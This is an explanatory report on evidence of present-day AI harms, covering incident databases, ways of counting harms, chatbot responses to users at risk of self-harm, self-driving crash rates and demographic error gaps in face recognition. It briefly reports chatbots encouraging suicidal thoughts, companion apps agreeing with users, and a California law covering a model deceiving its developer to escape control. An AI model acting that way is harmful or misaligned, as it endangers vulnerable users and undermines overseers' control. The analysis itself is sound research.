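# Evidence of present-day harm from AI systems, and the standing of AI ethics as a research field

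## What counts as a present-day harm from AI, and what is AI ethics?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer system that works out from its input what prediction, recommendation, decision or content to produce. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, police forces use them to search for faces, welfare offices use them to choose which claims to check, and much of the public uses chatbots to get answers. A present-day harm from AI is an injury, loss or violation of rights that has already happened and in which an AI system played a part. Researchers, regulators and journalists have blamed AI for discrimination, lost privacy, fraud, sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) and damage to vulnerable users of chatbots. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and some of the disagreement about it arises because people use the word "harm" for actual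 injuries, faults found in tests and forecasts.

### Harm, flaw and forecast

A harm has a victim. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, gives the example of a face recognition error that contributed to the arrest of an innocent person.

A flaw measured in a laboratory may never harm anyone. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight language models in two ways. In the first test, the models divided 100 points among levels of social status, such as more and less prestigious universities, for a set of Chilean surnames. Seven of the eight gave surnames typical of the elite clearly more high-status points than common surnames, and for Gemini 3.6 Flash the gap was 62 points. In the second test, the same models scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, whose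 records were identical except for the name. For five models, including Gemini, the difference between elite and common surnames stayed within a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), a margin that the study had fixed in advance as too small to matter. Two models gave results too imprecise to call, and Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite names very slightly. Eight models are too few to settle how association and decision are related in general, but the results show that a model that links a name to wealth does not necessarily favour the wealthy.

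A predicted harm has not happened, and the argument for it usually runs from what a system can do to what somebody might do with it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Because the companies were acting on a possibility, their decision cannot be judged by counting victims. The report calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

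### Incidents and hazards

Two of the main lists of AI harms have different rules for what they include.

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If so, they exclude the event. The system need not be the main cause or have malfunctioned. A deepfake tool that works as designed is still implicated when a scammer uses it. Mere annoyance does not qualify as harm. The database classifies a danger that has not led to an event, such as a theoretical attack demonstrated in a paper, as an "issue" rather than an incident.

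The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has a pair of terms instead. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm must fall under one of four heads:

- injury to health, which includes mental health;
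- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss counted under property.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" such an incident. The word "indirectly" makes the definition of an incident broad. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's later reporting form, which lets a person report the system as a direct cause, a contributing factor or something that failed to act, and has further options for over-reliance and human error.

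The two rules treat near-harm differently. Suppose a fraudster clones a relative's voice, and the victim is about to send money when a bank employee steps in. The AI Incident Database classes this as an incident because the scheme would have succeeded without outside intervention, while Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the database counts the event as a near-harm, but it usually does not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

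They also differ over allegations, though less in practice than in their stated criteria. Atherton and McGregor state that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not adjudicate every factual claim, so a lawsuit can support an entry before any court has ruled on it. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm and does not mention allegations. But according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the organisation uses language models to sort news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and does not independently verify the stories. A false story in a reputable newspaper could therefore end up in either collection.

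Other bodies also differ on whether an incident requires actual harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in use and found that the European Union's AI Act bases its "serious incident" on harm that has occurred, while California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also covers certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, even if no one is injured. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported no consensus definition as of July 2025 and adopted one that includes near misses. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools several databases to reach 1,901 incidents, but includes the OECD's news events only if they report a harm that occurred. Totals based on such different definitions are not comparable without adjustment.

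These definitions all fit a sudden event, such as a car crash, better than a slow harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, use the term "standing conditions" for low-intensity harms that continue across a large population, with no clear beginning or single event to report. One of their examples is psychological harm from long use of chatbots. For any single conversation, it is impossible to say whether the user would have come to harm without the AI. Atherton and McGregor also classify a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events as an issue, so an audit finding that a hiring tool had marked down thousands of women would not by itself count as an incident. The absence of a database entry is therefore poor evidence that nobody was harmed.

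### Five kinds of evidence

A laboratory test shows what a system does under conditions that the tester sets. The tester can change one word, hold everything else fixed, and attribute any change in the output to that word. But the test may not resemble anything that happens outside the laboratory. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) contrasts "trick tests", contrived to draw out a biased answer, with tests built on realistic tasks. It found that even among the realistic tests, the bias measured in one use was largely uncorrelated with the bias in another. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standardised tests) for language models to check whether they measured what they were supposed to measure, and found at least one weakness in nearly every paper. Even a perfect benchmark could not account for how users interpret an output and what they then do, as *Reality Check* (2025)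 points out.

An audit is a systematic test for errors or unequal treatment, and it provides stronger evidence when the system is already in use. In a correspondence audit, a common design, the auditor submits applications that are identical except for a cue such as the name. According to Abdullah X, the model for this design is a 2004 field experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, who found that callback rates for fictitious résumés differed substantially depending on the race suggested by the name. They tested human employers, but the method also works on software. An audit of a deployed system can show that it treats similar cases differently, but not how many real applicants it has handled or whether the employer followed its advice.

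Evidence from a documented case concerns a named event and comes from a source such as a court judgment, a regulator's finding, a company's admission, or a well-sourced news report. One solid case refutes the claim that a harm is merely hypothetical, and it often shows how the harm happened in more detail than a statistic can. But it doesn't show how common the harm is. The strength of proof also varies between cases. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to write "allegedly" when describing a pending lawsuit, to keep that caution if the parties settle without an admission, and to state a violation outright if a court or regulator has formally found one.

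A prevalence estimate gives the share of a population that has experienced a harm, usually based on a survey or a company's own records. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers need such data wherever a harm has become too common for case reports to capture, as with sexual deepfakes, or is too private for people to report. Bengio and colleagues write that the occurrence of AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited. A high prevalence also does not establish that AI caused the harm, because many people in distress talk to chatbots, and some of them would be just as distressed if they did not.

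To show that an AI system caused a harm, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the system. In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses the system, so a later difference between the groups that is larger than luck would produce comes from the system. Where a trial is impossible, researchers can look for a similar comparison that arose by accident, such as two similar offices, one of which adopted a tool a year before the other. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17, describes trials as more common than before but still rare because they are expensive. It also gives an example of why they are worth the money. Developers of "explainable" AI had assumed that people would make better decisions if a system explained its output, but experiments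 showed that explanations could make people rely on the system too much and decide worse. Trials are still limited, because researchers cannot deliberately inflict a grave harm to measure it, and a few weeks with volunteers may not show much about years of ordinary use.

### Reading an error rate

Several disputes later in this report depend on a few statistical terms, which an invented example can illustrate. A welfare office runs 10,000 benefit claims through a system that gives each one a fraud score, and investigates every claim above a certain score, called the threshold. One claim in a hundred is fraudulent, so there are 100 fraudulent claims and 9,900 honest ones. This 1% is the base rate, meaning how common an outcome is in a group before any prediction. The system flags 90 of the fraudulent claims and 495 of the honest ones. Its false positive rate is the share of honest claims it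 wrongly flags, which is 495 out of 9,900, or 5%.

With a 5% false positive rate, the office is now investigating 585 people, and 495 of them, about 85%, have done nothing wrong. Both figures are accurate, so the vendor can advertise the 5% while a claimants' lawyer complains of the 85%. They differ so much because fraud is rare. If one claim in ten were fraudulent and the system's error rates stayed the same, honest people would make up only a third of those flagged. The office could also raise the threshold for flagging a claim. If the system then flagged 60 fraudulent claims and 99 honest ones, the false positive rate would drop to 1%, but the office would miss 40 frauds instead of 10.

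Exposure is the number of people, uses or decisions for which a given harm was possible. For wrongful investigation, exposure is the 9,900 honest claims. If the office doubles its caseload and nothing else changes, wrongful investigations double to 990. The harm rate (harm divided by exposure) is still 5%, and the system is no worse than before.

Real estimates can also show bad outcomes rising in number while their rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Bad responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of bad responses fell from roughly 60% to 33%. These numbers are rough because the researchers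 extended OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, and their simulation put only 59% of the weight on exposure rising while the rate fell. A bad response also doesn't necessarily injure anyone. Still, someone who saw only the rise in bad responses might conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous per conversation, while the estimates suggest the opposite.

### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is the research field that studies fairness, accountability, privacy and other social effects of AI. Its two main conferences, both founded in 2018, are FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Peter Asaro, a scholar of media and technology, doubts in an essay excerpted by Public Seminar that it is a distinct field, and suggests that "ethics" may be the wrong word for concerns that are often about social justice. AI safety is the research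 field concerned mainly with dangerous capabilities, misuse and loss of control of advanced AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers mostly tried to anticipate risks from what AI systems can do. They also found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Even so, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field. Safety research also covers some present-day harms. The *International AI Safety Report* discusses fraud and intimate imagery that already have victims, although its 2026 edition leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had included.

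Judging AI ethics and its claims requires answering three questions. What harm have people documented, and with what kind of evidence? Are the field's concerns speculative, resting on laboratory flaws and forecasts with nobody yet hurt? How does research on AI harms differ from advocacy, which aims to win support for a position or policy, whether or not its evidence is sound? Both advocates and researchers may present strong or weak evidence, so knowing who wrote a study, or why, does not settle whether its evidence holds.

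## How many AI harms have been recorded, and what do the counts show?

Most published figures for the number of AI harms come from a few public databases that draw mainly on news reports. The AI Incident Database listed 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of AI. The yearly number had stayed under 100 until 2022. The rise does not by itself show that AI has become more harmful, because the count would also have gone up if more people had used AI that was no more harmful per use, or if journalists had written about it more.

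### From news story to record

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors pass on articles they come across, although some run keyword searches or use machine translation to find cases outside the English-language press. Human editors then decide whether AI played a large enough part for the event to be included, and group reports of the same event under one numbered record. By the end of July 2026 the numbering had reached 1618. Stanford HAI rates these records higher in quality than automatically collected ones, but notes that the manual process is slow and that coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases.

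The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses language models to sort clusters of news articles about the same event, which come from a news-tracking service. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor in the first half of 2026. In mid-September it showed about 17,600 incidents and hazards combined, though the displayed total dropped by several hundred within days.

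Some of that volume is repetition. The software processes four days of news at a time, so an article that appears a week after an event can become a new record. One "incident" dated 14 September 2026 concerns Iowa's plans for spending money from a settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers. Two hazards dated 12 September appear to describe the same call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for slower AI development. The monitor also lists some warnings as hazards, including a speech by China's minister of state security about foreign misuse of AI and an appeal for regulation by the UN's human rights chief.

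A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), holds over 2,000 cases, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026). As its name suggests, it also covers automated systems that might not count as AI, and disputes as well as injuries. Like the other two, it gathers cases from public reports, and no one is required to submit any.

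The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds no events of its own. It runs the records of the AI Incident Database through a language model, which labels each one by type of risk, cause and severity. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give the breakdown as it stood on 10 June 2026:

| Type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
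| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |
| Total | 1,498 | 100% |

People who used AI to do harm therefore account for more records than AI systems that failed. MIT also reports that fraud and scams made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, and that generators of images, video and voices are now involved in about half of all reported incidents. The share attributed to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period. Such failures did not necessarily become rarer, since their share would also fall if the total number of incidents grew faster than the number of failures.

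The labels have had little checking. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presents the classifier as a proof of concept, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot comparison with human experts that covered only ten incidents. Still, Mylius had a sound reason for building the classifier. He told TIME that when a database lumps self-driving cars together with chatbots, it is very hard to see trends in either.

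### How editors and sources shape the totals

The AI Incident Database added 148 records between May and July 2026, compared with 108 in the three months to the end of January. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 into ten groups. The largest are scams and impersonation (27) and political influence operations (25). Fourteen of the 25 political records and one of the scam records come from Kosovo.

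The many records from Kosovo resulted from a search by Atherton, who edits the database, rather than from the country suddenly becoming a world centre of AI disinformation. He noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election, looked more closely at the local press, and then worked backwards to earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. The events are as real as any others in the database, and most would probably have stayed unknown outside the country without his search. But they more than doubled the number of records in the political group, and a similar search in many other countries might have done the same. Atherton warns readers against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The previous batch also had a cluster of fake videos and adverts from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, some of them dated to 2023 and 2024 (AI Incident Database,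 2026).

Late additions also change the totals for past years. One record added in the summer of 2026 concerns an arrest in Maryland in June 2021. Stanford HAI's chart evidently counts incidents by when they happened, since it begins in 2012, eight years before the database existed. According to a footnote, the numbers for earlier years keep changing. The comparison between 2024 and 2025 is therefore provisional. If anything, it understates the rise, because editors had a year longer to add incidents from 2024.

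The choice of database can matter even more than the editor's interests. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed, or credibly might have harmed, someone under 18. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them (86%), AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. Most of this gap is due to the sizes of the collections, but the 1,143 cases are also a larger share of the OECD's entries (about 8%) than the 47 are of the AI Incident Database (about 3%). The researchers removed duplicates, which may have widened the gap if they credited events that appeared in several databases to the OECD.

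Two members of the team read each report and coded the harm to the child. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total, and psychological harm for another 409. The researchers also coded what had gone wrong, attributing 779 cases to how people had deployed or governed the system, 297 to misuse, and only 196 to the behaviour of the model itself. They argue from this that testing models alone cannot anticipate most of the documented harm to children.

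The argument is plausible, but its numbers are uncertain. In a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement on what had gone wrong scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is the usual minimum for firm conclusions. Jiao and colleagues call those findings provisional. News stories may also lack the technical detail needed to show whether a model was at fault. The ranking of harms also does not show which ones happen to children most often. A sexual deepfake at a school leads to a police report and news coverage, whereas a slowly growing dependence on a chatbot seldom leads to either, and the researchers say they have probably undercounted harms of that kind.

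### What a count is made of

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a count of incidents mixes together exposure, the harm rate and people's willingness to notice and report harm. As a formula:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms that reach the database

Recorded incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, a factor of 1.55. If the reported share stayed the same, the harm rate fell by 22% if exposure to AI doubled, but rose by 24% if exposure grew by only a quarter. The count alone can't show whether the harm rate rose or fell, and nobody has the figure for total AI use needed to work it out.

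The share of harms that get reported is also hard to estimate. Before a harm enters the database, somebody has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, write it down and disclose it. The report then has to reach the database, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If half the cases dropped out at each of these six steps, one harm in 64 would be recorded. A US chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media is much more likely than that to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this case with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. No single applicant has the means to sue, no journalist hears of it, and the bank eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

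Coverage of AI incidents has grown, but its share of all AI news has fallen, according to the OECD. That share is an unreliable way to correct for growing press attention, because the amount of AI news is a poor proxy for the amount of AI use. A stock market boom in AI companies, for example, would increase AI news without exposing anyone to harm. Surveys don't rely on press coverage. In one that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025, but among those with incidents, the proportion that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

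To separate exposure from harm, Mengesha and colleagues first have the analyst ask a question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to be counted and T is the timeframe. Specifying these parts matters because "Are chatbots dangerous for teenagers?" has no numerical answer, while suicides among teenage users per year and bad replies per thousand conversations can both be counted and may move in opposite directions.

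The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two successive periods, using the best evidence available. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports. Tier 2 is an estimate that combines partial sources, such as a census and a survey. Tier 3 is a plausible range estimated by experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst assigns tier 4 and gives no estimate. The weaker of the two estimates limits confidence in the result.

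The directions of the trends in exposure and in the harm rate then place the harm on one of four trajectories:

- *escalating*, if exposure and the harm rate are both rising;
- *mitigating*, if exposure is rising but the harm rate is falling;
- *concentrating*, if exposure is falling but the harm rate is rising;
- *receding*, if both are falling.

If either trend is too flat or too uncertain, the harm is unclassifiable. The labels describe only the direction of the trends, so a "mitigating" harm can still injure more people every year. Mengesha and colleagues take a mitigating trend as a sign that safeguards are working. This is often reasonable, but a rate can also fall because newer users of a product are less vulnerable than early ones.

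### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

Their main example is the estimate, mentioned earlier, of how often chatbots respond badly to US users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Several families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, so the databases contain such cases. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Only six of the twelve concerned individual people, while three reported safety tests and three were general accounts, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. When a language model estimated the number of harmful events behind the records, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two of the general accounts.

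The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general accounts, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They regard counts from public databases as a minimum for the true amount of harm, because so much goes unreported. This example shows that the counts can be treated as a minimum only after someone has read the entries.

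No source counts the conversations themselves, so the researchers used proxies (tier 2). ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, and the researchers assumed that 18% of them were in the US. To include other chatbots, they divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60% over the period. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.

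OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this rate to all chatbots, and counting one conversation per user, gives about 51,000 conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 a week in December 2025. The yearly totals are about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

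OpenAI had also tested how often its models gave an undesired answer in such conversations. From its results the researchers estimated that ChatGPT answered badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% of the time in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update. Bad responses then total about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They grew by a factor of 1.7 while exposure grew by a factor of 3, so the harm rate changed by 1.7 ÷ 3, or about 0.56, and fell from 60% to 33%. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, which would mean that the rate had nearly doubled. Its stated result of 0.55 and its conclusion are correct apart from rounding.)

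The annual totals hide a sudden drop in harm during 2025 and make it look as if harm grew steadily. The paper's inputs imply that chatbots gave about 31,000 bad responses a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025, although seven times as many people were having these conversations by then. The total for 2025 was still higher than for 2024 because many more people were using the old models in the first seven months of the year.

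An error in the 0.15% share would not change the estimated harm rate. OpenAI measured the share once, near the end of the period, and its category of explicit planning or intent is narrower than seeking support over self-harm. But if the true share was double, there were twice as many conversations and twice as many bad responses, so the rate stays the same. The estimated fall in the rate therefore depends on OpenAI's test results and on the timing of the growth in users.

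Those test results came from conversations that OpenAI called "challenging", and ordinary ones probably go wrong less often. The 60% figure is therefore probably too high for everyday use, and so is the estimate of millions of bad responses derived from it. OpenAI gave some results only as graphs or relative changes, and none for models older than GPT-4o, so the flat 60% for early 2024 is an assumption. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product. The improvement between models is more believable than the rates themselves, since OpenAI gave them all the same kind of test, but it may not fully carry over to very long conversations, where models tend to behave worse.

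The weakest assumption is that every other chatbot behaved like ChatGPT and improved on the same dates. Google's Gemini, the second largest, had published no comparable figures by May 2026. If no chatbot had improved, 60% of the 12 million conversations in 2025, or 7.2 million, would have gone badly. The paper's estimate of 4 million therefore implies that better models prevented 3.2 million bad responses. If only ChatGPT improved, and it had 60% of the conversations, its share at the end of the year, then its improvements prevented about 1.9 million bad responses. That leaves 5.3 million, a harm rate of 44%. The rate would still fall, but by about a quarter instead of nearly half, and total harm would more than double.

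So the direction of the trend holds even under pessimistic assumptions about the other chatbots, provided that they did not get much worse. It may still be wrong for particular groups. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps such as Character.AI. These apps let users talk to invented personalities and tend to agree with what users say. Character.AI had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, too few to move the overall average much, so it could have got worse without a noticeable change in the total. The calculation also leaves out the people whom chatbots talked out of harming themselves.

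Mengesha and colleagues used a simulation to express their uncertainty. It gave 59% of the weight to a mitigating trend, 32% to an unclassifiable one and 10% to an escalating one. These percentages depend on margins of error that the researchers chose by judgement. The simulation also varied harm and exposure independently, even though the researchers had calculated harm from exposure. An error in the number of users would raise or lower both together without changing the rate, so varying them independently makes the trend look less certain than it is. A bigger doubt is whether OpenAI's tests resemble real conversations, and more simulation cannot resolve it.

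### Harms without a trend, and the duty to report

The same method failed on three other harms. For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, one set of industry data showed breaches falling from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attributed the fall at large firms to noise. They also had no usable figure for exposure, because attackers conceal their activity and failed attacks go unreported. For wrongful arrests after a face recognition error, they found a few documented cases a year but no inventory of searches by state and local police. For investment scams that use deepfakes, harm and exposure both seemed to be rising, but the researchers could not tell which was rising faster.

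The analysis was much more successful for self-driving cars. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes. The reports show 537 incidents of injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly property damage. Industry figures suggest that the cars' mileage grew from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 incidents per million miles to about 5.5. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, but the simulation gave a mitigating trend 91% of the weight. Unlike in the other cases, the count depends on a legal duty to report rather than on journalists' judgement of what is newsworthy.

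Few other uses of AI carry such a duty. A survey of the law as of May 2026 by Mengesha and colleagues describes two reporting duties under the EU's AI Act. Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must report them to the EU's AI Office. Each report can lead to an investigation, but no body is responsible for combining or publishing the reports. The definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

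Mengesha and colleagues report that the US has no general federal counterpart, only state laws. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models, and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither law requires a company to report a sexual deepfake or an unfairly rejected job application, or to make its reports public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats who must report, what they must report and what happens afterwards as separate design decisions. European and American lawmakers have made those decisions mainly with investigation and emergencies in mind, and Mengesha and colleagues expect little new public data from either set of rules.

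## Who is harmed when face recognition makes mistakes?

Nobody can say how often a face recognition search leads to a wrongful arrest in the US, because there is no count of how often police run these searches. The software's errors are easier to study, since a laboratory can run thousands of searches with known answers. But several people make decisions between a false match and an arrest, so a laboratory error rate can't be converted directly into a number of victims.

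### How a search works

An investigator starts with a probe image, a photograph of an unknown person that may come from a shop's security camera. Software turns the face into a set of numbers and compares it with the photographs in a database, often pictures that police took of people they had arrested. Each comparison produces a similarity score on a scale that the software's developer chose. These scores are not probabilities, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software. A score of 0.9, for example, does not mean a 90% chance that two photographs show the same person.

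The software then returns a candidate list, which police can set to include either a fixed number of the best-scoring photographs or only those that score above a threshold. A fixed-number list is never empty, so if the person in the probe image is not in the database, everyone on it is the wrong person. A high threshold leaves the list empty in most of these cases, but also misses more people who are in the database. An officer is then supposed to compare the candidates with the probe image by eye, and investigators are supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

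The false positive rate of a database search is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. This rate usually rises as the database grows. If two photographs of different people have a probability *p* of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *N* photographs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In an example from NIST, *p* is one in 100,000 and the database holds 20,000 relevant photographs, so the chance is about 18%. An algorithm that rarely makes a mistake when comparing two faces can therefore make many when searching a large database. The formula does not apply to some newer algorithms, which do not compare the photographs one by one.

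### From Gender Shades to the latest tests

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made unequal error rates in face analysis widely known. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out, the study tested software that guesses a person's gender, not software that identifies people. The programs did much worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men, and Microsoft soon improved its program by balancing the training data.

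A year later, NIST studied recognition itself. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported differences between demographic groups. According to a press account excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Native Americans had the highest false positive rate. Companies such as Amazon had objected that earlier studies used outdated algorithms or ran the systems improperly, but that objection was harder to make against NIST, a federal laboratory.

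The software has since improved. The error rate on searches of a large mugshot database fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people. Current algorithms ranked that portrait first in searches using several of his other photographs, including one in full profile.

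Error rates still differ between groups. Among the ten best algorithms in NIST's March 2025 results for comparing pairs of photographs, the false positive rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times that for Eastern Europeans, and the rate for women was 4.6 times that for men. The Federation of American Scientists also cites a 358-fold gap between West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 for the top algorithm. That figure is much less reliable than the averages because it compares two narrow groups with limited data. The chief scientist of a leading vendor told the federation that the racial gap in practice is only about 1.5-fold, but the remark was private and the scientist has an interest in the answer.

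The gap also depends heavily on the algorithm. In NIST's database searches, one algorithm returned false positives for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women, while another kept every group within three times the Eastern European women's rate. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the first algorithm more chances to err, but far too few to explain a 200-fold gap. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes most false positives to anatomical similarity between faces, which causes errors even when the photographs are pristine.

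### The test of the UK police database

Those results concern algorithms that companies submit for testing, which may differ from the ones police forces use. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the UK's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, provides more direct evidence. The laboratory tested the algorithm from the German company Cognitec that British police use to search the Police National Database.

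The test used photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and police cadets, of whom 168 were White, 111 Black, 98 Asian and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 reference images, nearly all real custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from each of the three main ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the same person. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in all but three of these. In another 3,914 searches, the person was not in the database, so any result above the threshold was a false positive.

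| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black subjects was about 140 times the rate for White subjects. This ratio is unreliable because the White rate probably comes from a single error. The laboratory does not publish the number of errors, but it gives both the White rate and its standard error (a measure of how far chance might have moved the rate) as 0.04%. The two are equal when only one person in a group has any false positives. For one person among 168 to produce an average of 0.04%,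 about one in 15 of that person's searches must have gone wrong, which fits one mistake. With no mistakes the ratio would have been infinite, and with two it would have been about 70.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, reported that the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women. This much-quoted comparison is based on published rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women, and the 0.1% comes entirely from the single mistake described above.

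The racial inequality in errors is well established. At a threshold of 0.75, where White subjects also had a fair number of false positives, the rate for Black subjects was ten times as high, and at 0.7 it was still more than four times as high. A threshold of 0.9 removed the false positives but caused the system to miss people who were in the database. It failed in 13% of searches for Black subjects, 9% for White subjects and 2% for Asian subjects.

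These figures don't measure the error rate of real police searches. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the national database holds about 19 million custody images, roughly a hundred times as many as the test used, so there are far more chances of a false match. Police also often search with images from security cameras or phones, whereas most of the test photographs were clear and well posed.

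### Who bears the risk

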